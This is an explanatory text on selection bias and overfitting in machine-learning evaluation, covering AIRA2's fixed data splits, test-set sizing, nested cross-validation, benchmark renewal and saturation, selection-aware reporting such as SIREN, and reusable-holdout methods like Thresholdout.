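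Scoring solutions on different random splits also loses the benefit of shared noise. If 100 solutions all have a true accuracy of 90% and each is scored on its own 1,000 independent examples, the best score is 2.4 points too high on average. If they are all scored on the same 1,000 examples and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, about the level found among ImageNet models, the excess falls to 1.5 points. A common split also makes it easier to pick a good solution when they differ in quality. However, an agent that receives scores from the same examples for days may gradually overfit to them.

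### A hidden split for the search and another for the final choice

AIRA2, an agent built mainly by researchers at Meta, uses a fixed split to test which of these problems matters more. Before the search begins, the system randomly divides the labelled data into three parts and keeps the division the same for every candidate and every repeated run:

| Part | Share of labelled data | What it is for | What the agents see |
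|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 80% | Fitting models | Examples and labels |
| Search set | 10% | Deciding which solutions to develop further | Only the score |
| Final validation set | 10% | Choosing the solution to submit | Nothing |

A separate program calculates all the scores, so agents cannot report their own. The competition's test set stays outside the search and is used only to score the system's final submission.

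The search is adaptive by design. The system keeps a population of solutions, ranks them by search score and asks agents to modify or combine the better ones. The solution in place $r$ out of $N$ gets the weight

$$w_r = (N+1-r)^{1/T}$$

and the system picks solutions with probabilities in proportion to their weights. A smaller $T$ makes it favour high ranks more strongly. At $T = 1$, the best of 100 solutions is about twice as likely to be the starting point for the next attempt as one in the middle. A lucky search score can therefore influence many later solutions. The final validation set has no such influence, so for that choice we can treat the candidates as fixed in advance.

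Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 of the MLE-bench competitions. Their main measure was the percentage of human leaderboard entries that a solution would have beaten. AIRA2 averaged 81.5% after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, compared with 72.7% for the best earlier agent. In earlier work, agents had stopped improving or got worse during long searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from their experiments that noise in the evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, caused this apparent overfitting.

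AIRA2's lead over earlier agents does not isolate the effect of the fixed split, because AIRA2 also ran eight GPUs in parallel and let its agents debug their code over many steps, where earlier systems gave them a single attempt at a time. AIRA2 also had one disadvantage, since it held back a fifth of the labelled data from training while earlier agents could use all of it.

The improvement between 24 and 72 hours is more informative, because AIRA2 used the same search examples throughout. If its agents had been fitting those examples at the expense of generalisation, test scores should eventually have fallen. This agrees with the compression experiments by Bertran and colleagues, in which agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a separate holdout. But a rising test score doesn't rule out some overfitting, since real improvements could have outweighed it. Selection on the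 final validation set could also have hidden some of the overfitting by removing solutions that suited only the search examples.

"Noise" and "overfitting" also partly overlap as explanations. An agent that keeps a solution because of a lucky split has selected on noise, and its validation score will be too high even if it has memorised nothing. The AIRA2 results are evidence against the stronger claim that long searches inevitably make a validation set unreliable. They suggest that before concluding an agent has searched for too long, a developer should make the scores consistent and keep agents from calculating them.

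The three-way split also makes scores noisy when labels are scarce. In a competition with 100,000 labelled examples, the search and final validation sets have 10,000 each, and the score of a solution with 80% accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled examples, each set has only 100, and the standard error is 4 percentage points. Chance would then largely determine the final choice, even though that choice would be independent of the search.

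## Fresh test data and reporting that accounts for selection

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to choose a model by any method, then score it once on examples that were not used to choose it. The model is fixed before anyone looks at those examples, so the formulas for a single model apply again, even if the developer compared ten thousand candidates. The developer has to commit to reporting the score before seeing it, because publishing only good final scores would again select for high scores.

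### What a final test costs

Suppose the best existing model has a population accuracy of 90% and a new one has 91%. Let $g$ be the gain, here 0.01, and let $V$ be the variance, on a single example, of the difference between the two models' results. A test at the usual 5% significance level will detect the gain 80% of the time if the number of examples is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{g^2}$$

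If the developer scores the models on separate test sets, $V$ is the sum of the two models' variances, $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.91 \times 0.09 \approx 0.172$. Scoring both on the same test set takes fewer examples, because examples that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. $V$ is then $d - g^2$, where $d$ is the share of examples that exactly one model gets right.

| Comparison | Share with exactly one model right | Fresh examples needed |
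|---|---|---|
| Separate test sets | – | 13,500 for each model |
| Same examples, independent mistakes | 17.2% | 13,500 |
| Same examples, correlation of 0.6 | 6.9% | 5,400 |
| Same examples, nearly identical models | 2.0% | 1,600 |

The third row uses roughly the correlation found among ImageNet models. In the last row, only the new model would be right on about 23 examples and only the old one on about 8, which is enough to tell them apart. Even 1,600 examples is more than three times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

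These figures assume that the true gain is one point. A one-point lead measured during the search is partly luck. If half of it is luck, the developer has to detect a gain of half a point, which takes about 22,000 examples at a correlation of 0.6.

### When a fresh set stops being fresh

Developers can keep the final examples separate from the data used in the search, as Kaggle does with its private split and AIRA2 does with the data for its final choice. This protection lasts for one decision. If a developer changes the model after a disappointing final score, the new model depends on that score, and the final examples are now serving as a validation set. Someone who tests five equally good versions on 10,000 final examples and reports the best will overstate its accuracy by only about 0.35 points if the scores are independent.

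A test set can also stop being fresh even if no single developer misuses it. If fifty teams each score one model and the field adopts the winner's method, next year's models depend on this year's scores. But a new test set stays fresh for every model finished before its release, however often people score those models. This is why researchers could run dozens of old classifiers on the rebuilt ImageNet test set without biasing any individual score.

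### Nested cross-validation

With only a few hundred labelled examples, a separate final set may be too small to be useful. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends nested cross-validation for this situation. It is the procedure with which Varma and Simon removed nearly all of the bias in their gene-expression simulations. With 1,000 examples, five outer parts and two inner parts, it works as follows:

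1. Divide the examples into five parts of 200 and set one part aside.
2. Split the other 800 into two halves. For each combination of settings, train on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores.
3. Take the settings with the best average, train a model with them on all 800 examples, and score it once on the 200 that were set aside.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with each of the other four parts set aside, and average the five final scores.

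Each final score comes from examples that did not influence the settings of the model being scored. With 30 combinations of settings, the procedure takes $5 \times (30 \times 2 + 1) = 305$ training runs, compared with 60 for choosing the settings once by two-part cross-validation.

The best settings may well differ across the five rounds, so the average measures the whole procedure of searching and then training, not any particular model. To get a model to use, the developer runs the search again on all 1,000 examples, and the extra data usually make the result slightly better than the estimate. The method fails if the developer makes any choice outside the loop, for example by first using all the data to pick the input features.

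The extra computing that nested cross-validation needs is often unnecessary when the aim is only to choose a learning method. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 methods on 115 datasets. They found that ordinary cross-validation, despite its biased scores, generally led to a method about as good as the one nested cross-validation would have picked, provided the methods had few settings to tune. Cawley's earlier work with Talbot had found that careless tuning could produce a significant difference between classifiers that were practically tied. The two results are compatible because choosing the worse of two nearly equal classifiers reduces accuracy very little, even though a paper that reports a significant difference between them is wrong.

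### Tests renewed on a schedule

Benchmark organisers can also replace the test set regularly. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, describe ArxivRoll, which produces a new benchmark every six months from recent papers on the preprint site arXiv. A program turns passages from the papers into multiple-choice questions in which a language model must put shuffled sentences back in order, fill in missing sentences or pick the text that comes next. Liang and colleagues keep the questions secret until they have tested the models, then publish the questions and mark them as expired. The idea comes from the one-time pad, a cipher that is secure only if no key is used twice.

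Liang and colleagues generated one benchmark 32 times from the same papers to check that the results don't depend on how the program happens to cut up the text. A small Llama model's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one point across the versions. The model rankings also agreed fairly well with Chatbot Arena's, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 for the three question types.

The published scores are much less precise than this suggests. On the sentence-ordering questions, the scores of commercial models have standard errors of 5 to 9 points in each of eight academic fields, which implies only about 35 to 50 questions per field. Some models probably also lost points for how they wrote their answers, since Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens and accepted only exact matches. On the computer science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 31% but the larger Qwen3-14B scored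 only 5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Freshness also depends on when the models were trained. The published results come from an edition labelled 2024b, but some of the models tested, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2, came out in 2025. Their developers could not have seen the questions, but the training data may have included the papers the questions were based on.

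Renewal brings in distribution shift as well, because new questions differ from old ones in topic and difficulty. ArxivRoll's measure of overestimation has this problem in an extreme form. For a public benchmark with score $a$ and an ArxivRoll test in the same field with score $b$, its main component is

$$\frac{2(a-b)}{a+b}$$

A model that answers 60% of a public set of mathematics questions and correctly orders 25% of the shuffled passages from mathematics papers gets 0.82 on this measure. A model that had never seen the public questions could have the same two scores, and so the same value, because ordering sentences is a different task and may be harder. The measure therefore cannot distinguish contamination or overfitting from a change of task.

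Organisers can estimate the shift between two editions by testing a few unchanged models on both. If those models lose three points, the new edition is probably harder. But this estimate is noisy too. With 1,000 questions per edition, the change in a 90%-accurate model's score has a standard error of 1.3 points. Testing more models reduces this noise only partly, since they all answer the same questions.

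### What secrecy achieves by itself

A benchmark's organisers can instead keep one test set secret for years and run the models themselves or through a trusted third party. This makes it hard to train on the questions. The protection is weaker if the models run on a company's own servers, because the company then receives every question. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that private testing creates bottlenecks and prevents outsiders from checking the results. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selection, since a company can still submit many models and publish only the best score.

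Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined secrecy in a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, but they were studying saturation rather than overfitting. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish between the best models and are near the highest anyone has reached. If five models would each correctly answer 97% of all such questions, the benchmark is saturated even though every score is accurate. A benchmark can also overstate every model's score while still showing wide differences between them.

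To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues took the gap between the first and fifth models' scores, $s_1 - s_5$, and divided it by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

They rated saturation as high or very high when $S$ was at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

That count depends heavily on how they calculated the standard error. Test sets ranged from a few dozen examples to hundreds of thousands, and to keep the largest from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used $\sqrt n$ in place of $n$, so their formula treats a benchmark with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If its top five scores run from 89% to 91%, $S$ is 0.80 and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With the full 10,000 questions in the formula, the same gap is 4.7 standard errors and $S$ is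 practically zero. When they tried the ordinary formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order was similar.

Public and private benchmarks were about equally saturated, and the study concludes that private test sets should not be the only long-term defence. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the risk of saturation, we would expect one saturated benchmark among those four instead of two, and no statistical test could reliably detect that difference.

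Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the best models after long use. The evidence for expert curation is stronger than the evidence against secrecy, but crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that age may explain part of the difference. In a joint analysis of all the factors, age and test-set size had the most consistent associations with saturation. The association with size follows partly from how saturation is calculated, since a larger test set has a smaller standard error.

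None of this measures whether secrecy prevents overfitting. Measuring that would require comparing the models' scores on the old secret questions with their scores on new questions of the same kind.

### Reporting when there is no fresh data

A developer who has used up all the labelled data can still report the search honestly. The report must at least state the number of candidates, which the averages and quartiles that Weng demands do not include. A reader who learns that a 90% score on 2,000 examples was the best of 30 can work out that luck would add about 1.4 points if the candidates were equally good and independent. The real inflation is usually smaller, but if earlier scores guided later candidates, the number of candidates alone does not bound it.

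*Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, proposes reporting the expected best validation score for every budget up to the one the developer used. Suppose a random search has produced $B$ scores, sorted as $v_1 \le \dots \le v_B$. If we draw $m$ of them at random, with replacement, the best is at most $v_i$ with probability $(i/B)^m$. The expected best score is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^m - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^m\right]$$

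Which of two methods is better can depend on the budget. Suppose one method always scores 88%, while another scores 90% in a fifth of its runs and 84% in the rest. After $m$ runs, the second method's expected best score is $90 - 6 \times 0.8^m$, which is 85.2% for one run, 87.5% for four and just over 88% for five. The second method is therefore the better choice only with a budget of at least five runs. In its case studies, *Show Your Work* found that the best model consistently depended on the budget.

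Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate tends to be too low and that confidence intervals built from it are poor. The bias arises because the formula assumes runs are drawn with replacement. With 50 runs and a budget of 50, such a draw misses the best run 36% of the time, although a developer who made those 50 runs would have it. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative. However, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three such estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. Dodge and colleagues suggest that low variance may matter more than lack of bias.

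All of these estimators describe the best *validation* score, including the part that is due to chance. The curve therefore rises with the budget even if all the models are equally good. A budget curve makes comparisons between searches fairer, but it doesn't measure how well the selected model will do on new data.

The bootstrap can estimate how much selection inflated the reported score. The developer needs a table showing which examples each candidate got right, including the rejected candidates. A program draws $n$ examples from this table with replacement, picks the candidate that scores best on them, and subtracts that candidate's score on the full table from its score on the drawn examples. The developer averages this difference over many draws to estimate the selection bias, then subtracts the estimate from the reported score.

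This correction is usually too small. The scores in the full table already include the luck of the original sample, which the bootstrap counts as real differences in quality. For many equally good, independent models, the earlier formulas imply that the bootstrap removes only $1/\sqrt 2$, or 71%, of the bias. When the models' true quality varies as much as the noise in their scores, it removes about 82%. In the example of 100 equally good models and 10,000 test examples, the bootstrap would lower the reported score by about 0.53 points, but the true bias is 0.75 points.

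Simultaneous confidence bounds use a margin wide enough to cover every candidate at once, so the bias does not have to be estimated. For 100 independent candidates with normally distributed scores, a 95% margin is 3.47 standard errors instead of 1.96. At 90% accuracy on 10,000 examples, this is 1.04 percentage points, about half the margin given by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. If the candidates share mistakes, bootstrapping the largest estimation error among them gives a narrower margin. The winner's score is still too high on average, but the lower end of its interval is a valid lower bound on its true accuracy.

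Leaderboards need a similar correction even when every developer submits one model to a fresh test. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports simulations, based on the Open LLM Leaderboard, in which the prompts varied at random. The top-ranked model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes publishing a set of models that could plausibly be the best, based on a bootstrap of the differences between models on the same questions. In synthetic data and six leaderboard tasks, this set contained the best model at least 95% of the time.

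### SIREN

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) describes trying several prompts on a small set of examples and reporting the winner's score as the default practice with language models. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a reporting method for this case. Given the shortlist that the prompt search produced, SIREN estimates how well the whole process of searching for a prompt and then using the result would do on new questions.

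SIREN begins when the search is over:

1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts, so that nothing can be added or changed.
2. Randomly split the evaluation questions into two halves.
3. Measure each prompt's accuracy, $S_i$, on the first half, and give it a weight proportional to $e^{S_i/\tau}$. The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the better prompts.
4. Measure all the prompts on the second half and take the weighted average of their scores.
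5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weights replace an outright choice because choosing between two nearly tied prompts can depend on a single question, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. In simulations with two such prompts, the 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with an outright choice and at least 93.7% of the time with weights.

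SIREN computes the interval with a form of bootstrap that gives each question one random multiplier. A question may help set the weights in one split and measure accuracy in another, so its multiplier applies to both uses. This takes little computing because it doesn't require rerunning the search or the language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They used eleven open models, four search budgets and two search methods: random search and DSPy, a program that writes and tests prompts automatically. The search used 100 questions, and the reported scores came from over 1,000 others. The table compares SIREN with reporting the best score on the shortlist. "Right verdicts" counts how often each method correctly showed whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

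| Subject and search | Best score minus reference, in points | SIREN minus reference | Right verdicts, best score | Right verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

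The reference value here comes from applying SIREN's own rule to 100,000 splits of the same questions, so SIREN's estimate was almost bound to be close to it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that SIREN removes a large selection bias. The rule also gives weight to every prompt on the shortlist, whereas a developer would normally use only the best one. In these experiments $\tau$ was 1, so a prompt with 35% accuracy got only about 5% more weight than one with 30%, and SIREN's estimate was close to the average accuracy of the shortlist.

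In the November revision, Zhang and colleagues added a comparison in which each method had its own target. The best score was only 0.22 points too high on average. Its typical error was about the same as SIREN's, 0.22 points against 0.24, and both methods gave the right verdict in 165 of 176 cases. This comparison probably understates the best score's error. They redrew questions from the same pool and treated each prompt's accuracy on that pool as its true accuracy, so any luck in the pool itself went unmeasured. It remains uncertain how far the winners' scores would fall on new questions.

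A simulation with known accuracies gives better evidence for the method. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 questions, the best score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 49% of the time. SIREN's interval contained it 94% of the time. Because the candidates are equally good, the winner's true accuracy is the same as the average, so it doesn't matter which of the two is the target.

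Zhang and colleagues also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation, which took 20 complete runs of the search, for one model on the law questions. SIREN's estimates were 0.66 points higher than the scores its rule got on the questions held out in each round, well within the sampling error.

SIREN corrects for choosing among the shortlisted prompts, but not for the search that produced the shortlist. In the MMLU-Pro experiments, the search never used the questions that determined the final report. If it had, the shortlist would have depended on the quirks of those questions, and splitting them again afterwards could not have removed that dependence. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended adaptive search to future work.

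## The reusable holdout

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Aaron Roth proposed a way for developers to use the same holdout repeatedly while searching for a model. Developers can use the training data however they like, but they can query the holdout only through a program whose answers reveal very little about any single example.

This idea comes from differential privacy, as do the noise-adding methods for adaptive queries. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics*, a review of genetic prediction in radiotherapy, gives the example of a group's average published before and after one person leaves. Anyone who knows the size of the group can calculate that person's value. Adding a little random noise to each average prevents this.

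### Why private answers stay accurate

Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that takes a holdout and returns an answer. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two holdouts $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set of answers $O$,

$$P\big(M(S)\in O\big) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(S')\in O\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, replacing one example changes the probability of any answer by at most about 5%. Exact scores don't meet this definition for any $\varepsilon$, because replacing one example can change the score from 90.00% to 90.01%, an answer that previously had probability zero. The usual remedy is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has longer tails than a bell curve. Replacing one of $n$ examples changes a score by at most $1/n$, so noise of scale $b$ gives $\varepsilon = 1/(nb)$. For 10,000 examples and a scale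 of one percentage point, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01.

Now suppose a developer sees only private answers and uses them to arrive at a model. A short argument limits how much better the model can look on the holdout than it really is:

1. Take any holdout example and imagine swapping it for a new one from the same distribution.
2. By the definition of privacy, the swap changes the probability that the developer ends up with any particular model by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.
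3. After the swap, the original example has no influence on the model, so the model gets it wrong as often as any new example.
4. Before the swap, the model's expected error on that example was therefore at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times its expected population error.

This holds for every example in the holdout, so

$$E[\text{population error}] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, E[\text{holdout error}]$$

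If the holdout error averages 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the population error averages at most 10.5%.

The developer can combine the answers by majority vote, feed them to a search program, or use them in any other way, because any calculation that uses only private answers is itself private. This property is called post-processing. The guarantee also extends to many adaptive queries. If each answer is private given the earlier ones, the whole sequence is private, and its $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the individual values. For 100 answers with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each, the sum is 1. A sharper calculation, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit, gives about 0.54, and this figure grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries.

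Older theories of stability required only that a procedure's output change little when one example changes. Exact scores meet this requirement, but a majority vote can still exploit them. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) therefore uses a distributional notion of stability, which limits how much changing one example can change the probabilities of the possible outputs.

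The swap argument covers only averages. To limit the chance of a large error, Dwork and colleagues calculated how much the developer's choice of model can reveal about the whole holdout. Call a holdout misleading for a model if it overstates the model's accuracy by more than $\tau$. For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most $e^{-2n\tau^2}$. Two holdouts differ in at most $n$ examples, so learning which model the developer chose can multiply the probability of any particular holdout by at most $e^{\varepsilon n}$. The chance that the holdout is misleading for the chosen model is then at most

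$$e^{\varepsilon n}\cdot e^{-2n\tau^2}$$

With 10,000 examples, a tolerance of five points and $\varepsilon = \tau^2 = 0.0025$, this is $e^{-25}$, or about one in 70 billion. A more careful proof gives nearly the same protection for $\varepsilon = \tau = 0.05$, which requires a twentieth of the noise. The logarithm of the multiplying factor is called max-information. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used a slightly relaxed version of it to cover searches that mix private answers with results that can be described in a few bits.

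Adding noise to the reported scores weakens the majority vote of random labellings. On 10,000 yes-or-no questions, chance moves a labelling's score by about half a point. If every reported score also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of two points, the developer will often misjudge which labellings to reverse. The vote of 1,000 labellings then scores about 52.4% instead of 60%, and getting back to 60% takes 17 times as many queries. But honest developers get the same noise, so their scores are typically off by about two points.

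### Thresholdout

Noise in every answer wastes accuracy whenever the training data already give the right answer. Thresholdout, the procedure that Dwork and colleagues designed for reusing a holdout, mostly uses the holdout to check values from the training set. Its operator chooses a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. The program first adds Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to $T$ to get a working threshold $\hat T$. It then treats each query as follows:

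1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Calculate the requested average on the training set and on the holdout.
3. Add new Laplace noise of scale $4\sigma$ to $\hat T$ and compare the result with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is no larger than the noisy threshold, return the training average.
5. If the difference is larger, return the holdout average plus Laplace noise of scale $\sigma$. Reduce the budget by one and set $\hat T$ again with new noise.

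Suppose $T$ is 4 points, $\sigma$ is 0.5 points and the budget is 2. The first draw of noise makes $\hat T$ 4.6 points, and a developer asks for the accuracy of three models in turn:

| Model | Training accuracy | Holdout accuracy | Difference | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.0% | 83.8% | 1.2 | 4.6 − 0.9 = 3.7 | 85.0% | 2 |
| B | 97.0% | 86.1% | 10.9 | 4.6 + 1.7 = 6.3 | 86.1% − 0.4 = 85.7% | 1 |
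| C | 91.0% | 87.5% | 3.5 | 3.2 + 1.5 = 4.7 | 91.0% | 1 |

Model B has overfitted the training data, so the developer gets a corrected figure and uses up one of the allowed corrections. The correction also resets $\hat T$, here to 3.2 points. For model C, the developer learns only that 91.0% is not far wrong. With less noise in the threshold, the answer would have been close to 87.5%. The answers put C 5.3 points ahead of B, but the holdout scores differ by only 1.4.

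Without noise in the threshold, a developer could adjust a query until the answer switched from one kind to the other, and work out the holdout average from the point where it switched. Repeating the same query and averaging the answers would cancel the noise in step 5, but each answer uses up some of the budget.

### An experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on a variant of Freedman's paradox. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 randomly generated variables and labels assigned by coin flip. The analyst looked for variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error in size. The classifier then predicted each example's label by a vote among up to 500 of these variables, chosen for having the strongest training correlations.

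With an ordinary holdout, the 500-variable classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, averaged over 100 runs. Its true accuracy was 50%. The earlier formulas explain the size of the error. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass both checks by luck, and their accidental correlation with the holdout labels averages 1.525 standard errors, or 0.01525. Added up over 500 variables, this gives a holdout score of

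$$\Phi\big(0.01525\sqrt{500}\big) \approx 63.3\%$$

The analyst then repeated the procedure, using Thresholdout to access the holdout, with a threshold of 0.04. A useless variable's correlations in the two sets rarely differ by more than that, so Thresholdout should mostly return the training correlation, and the choice of variables hardly depends on the holdout. The finished classifier should score about 70% on the training data. This is so far from its holdout score that Thresholdout returns a noisy value near 50%, and the analyst can now see that the classifier is still useless.

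Thresholdout lets small errors through. A classifier made from the five best variables would score about 53% on the training data, which is close enough to 50% that Thresholdout would probably confirm the score. Dwork and colleagues say that the scores it reports can be off by up to four points for this reason.

In a second experiment, the averages of 20 informative variables differed slightly between the two labels, enough to give each variable a correlation with the label of about six standard errors. A vote of those 20 alone would be right 60.6% of the time, but adding 480 useless variables would lower this to about 52%. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and the holdout showed no overfitting. Both experiments used artificial data and an analyst who combined many weak variables, the case where an ordinary holdout does worst.

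### The theorem and its improvement

Let $k$ be the total number of queries, $\tau$ the largest acceptable error and $\beta$ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. As long as fewer than $B$ queries have had a training average more than $\tau/2$ from the population value, Thresholdout's answers are all within $\tau$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\beta$, provided that

$$n \;\ge\; C\,\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\;\sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(k/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

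where $C$ is a constant. Apart from constants, the fraction is the number of examples needed for $k$ queries fixed in advance. The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with $n$, but the budget can grow only a little more slowly than $n^2$. A holdout twice as large supports about four times the budget. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds on adaptive queries, because most of Thresholdout's answers come from the training set.

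*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) strengthened the general link between privacy and accuracy. The first analysis by Dwork and colleagues required on the order of $\sqrt k/\tau^{2.5}$ examples to answer $k$ adaptive queries with added noise. Bassily and colleagues reduced this to $\sqrt k/\tau^2$, again ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 4.5 times fewer examples at a tolerance $\tau$ of five percentage points.

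Their proof uses a hypothetical monitor, an algorithm that takes the true distribution and the full exchange as input and selects the query with the largest error. The monitor's only information about the holdout data comes from private answers. Post-processing preserves privacy, so its selection is also private, and the selected query's error must be small on average. No other query has a larger error, so the proof needs no union bound over the queries. To get a bound that holds with high probability, the proof applies the monitor to many independent copies of the exchange and selects the worst query across all of them.

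The result also covers more complicated questions, such as what the lowest error is for any decision tree of a given size on the data. Bassily and colleagues showed that the link cannot be made much stronger, so large further improvements would have to come from a weaker kind of stability or a different method.

### What the guarantee costs in practice

The constants are a serious problem. For small budgets, the full proof requires about $1{,}536\,B\ln(4k/\beta)/\tau^2$ holdout examples. With 1,000 queries, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, this is nearly seven million. Collecting a new test set for each query would take about 2.1 million in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these settings for direct use, and their theorem does not cover the threshold and noise they used in their own experiment.

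Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found the same weakness in guarantees for simpler methods. They derived an improved bound for adding Gaussian noise to every answer and compared it with splitting the data into a separate piece for each query. The table shows how many adaptive queries each approach can answer to within ten points with 95% confidence, which we calculated from their formula.

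| Examples | Noise in every answer | A separate piece for each query |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 6 | 28 |
| 50,000 | about 230 | 118 |

Ten points is a very loose tolerance for comparing models, and even then adding noise does better only with the larger dataset. Rogers and colleagues call the failure to beat such simple baselines "a major obstacle to the practical adoption" of these techniques.

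Rogers and colleagues also attacked both methods on 5,000 examples, using an analyst who built the most damaging final query from the earlier answers. For plain noise, the proven limit on the error was within a factor of 2.5 of the error the attack produced, even after 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, the proven limit was much further above the error, and the gap grew with the number of queries. Thresholdout may therefore be much safer than its theorem suggests, although a better attack could still exist.

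Their own method, Guess and Check, takes advantage of this. The analyst uses one part of the data, however they like, to produce an estimate and a margin of error. A program checks both against the rest and returns them unchanged if they pass. If they fail, it returns a corrected answer and makes later checks stricter. The analyst doesn't have to set a budget in advance and can continue as long as most guesses pass. In their experiments, Guess and Check beat using separate pieces of the data, even for modest sample sizes.

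A reusable holdout would help most with small datasets, where researchers are least able to collect a new test set, but small datasets also need the most noise. With a holdout of 200 patients and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the Laplace noise added to a single answer has a scale of ten percentage points. Rogers and colleagues mention a 2018 variant of Thresholdout for the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and note that its guarantees need "unrealistically large" datasets.

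The reusable holdout is also a poor fit for ordinary tuning. *Testing Dwork's resuable holdout on grid-search* provides a Python version of Thresholdout and applies it to a grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list of settings. Because the search isn't adaptive, the only bias comes from picking the best score, which added at most 0.75 points in the earlier example of 100 models and 10,000 test examples. A threshold of four points is too large to catch that bias and would also hide most of the differences between the settings.

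Many modern networks get nearly every training example right, which creates another difficulty. If such a network scores 93% on the holdout, a query about it almost always exceeds a four-point threshold and uses some of the budget. The theorem allows any other dataset in place of the training set, so Thresholdout could compare the holdout score with the score on a visible validation set instead. The developer would then learn when the validation score had become badly inflated, but would need a second set of labelled examples.

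Someone also has to control access to the holdout. The guarantee fails if developers can download the labels, as they can for ImageNet's validation images, or get exact scores from another server. All developers using a holdout must share one budget, because teams with separate budgets could pool their answers. One careless team could therefore use up the budget for everyone.

### Yes-or-no answers without noise

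*The Generic Holdout*, by Preetum Nakkiran and Jarosław Błasiok, describes a method that allows many more queries by not returning numerical answers. A researcher explores one part of the data freely and proposes a hypothesis, such as "this model is more than 90% accurate". A test on the holdout returns only pass or fail. The researcher can use this result to choose the next hypothesis, but must stop once a small number $r$ of hypotheses have passed.

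The method works because the researcher learns almost nothing from a long run of failures. Suppose $r = 1$. The researcher could list every hypothesis without consulting the holdout, by assuming that each one fails. The real search follows the same list and stops at the first success, so the hypotheses are effectively fixed in advance and the ordinary union bound applies. In general, $k$ attempts with at most $r$ successes can lead to at most $k^r$ different hypotheses. If each test passes a false hypothesis with probability $p$, the chance of accepting any false one is at most $k^r p$.

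To pass, a model has to beat the claimed accuracy on the holdout by a certain margin. Hoeffding's inequality gives the following margins for a holdout of 10,000 examples and a 5% chance of any false acceptance.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Required margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.9 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.0 points |

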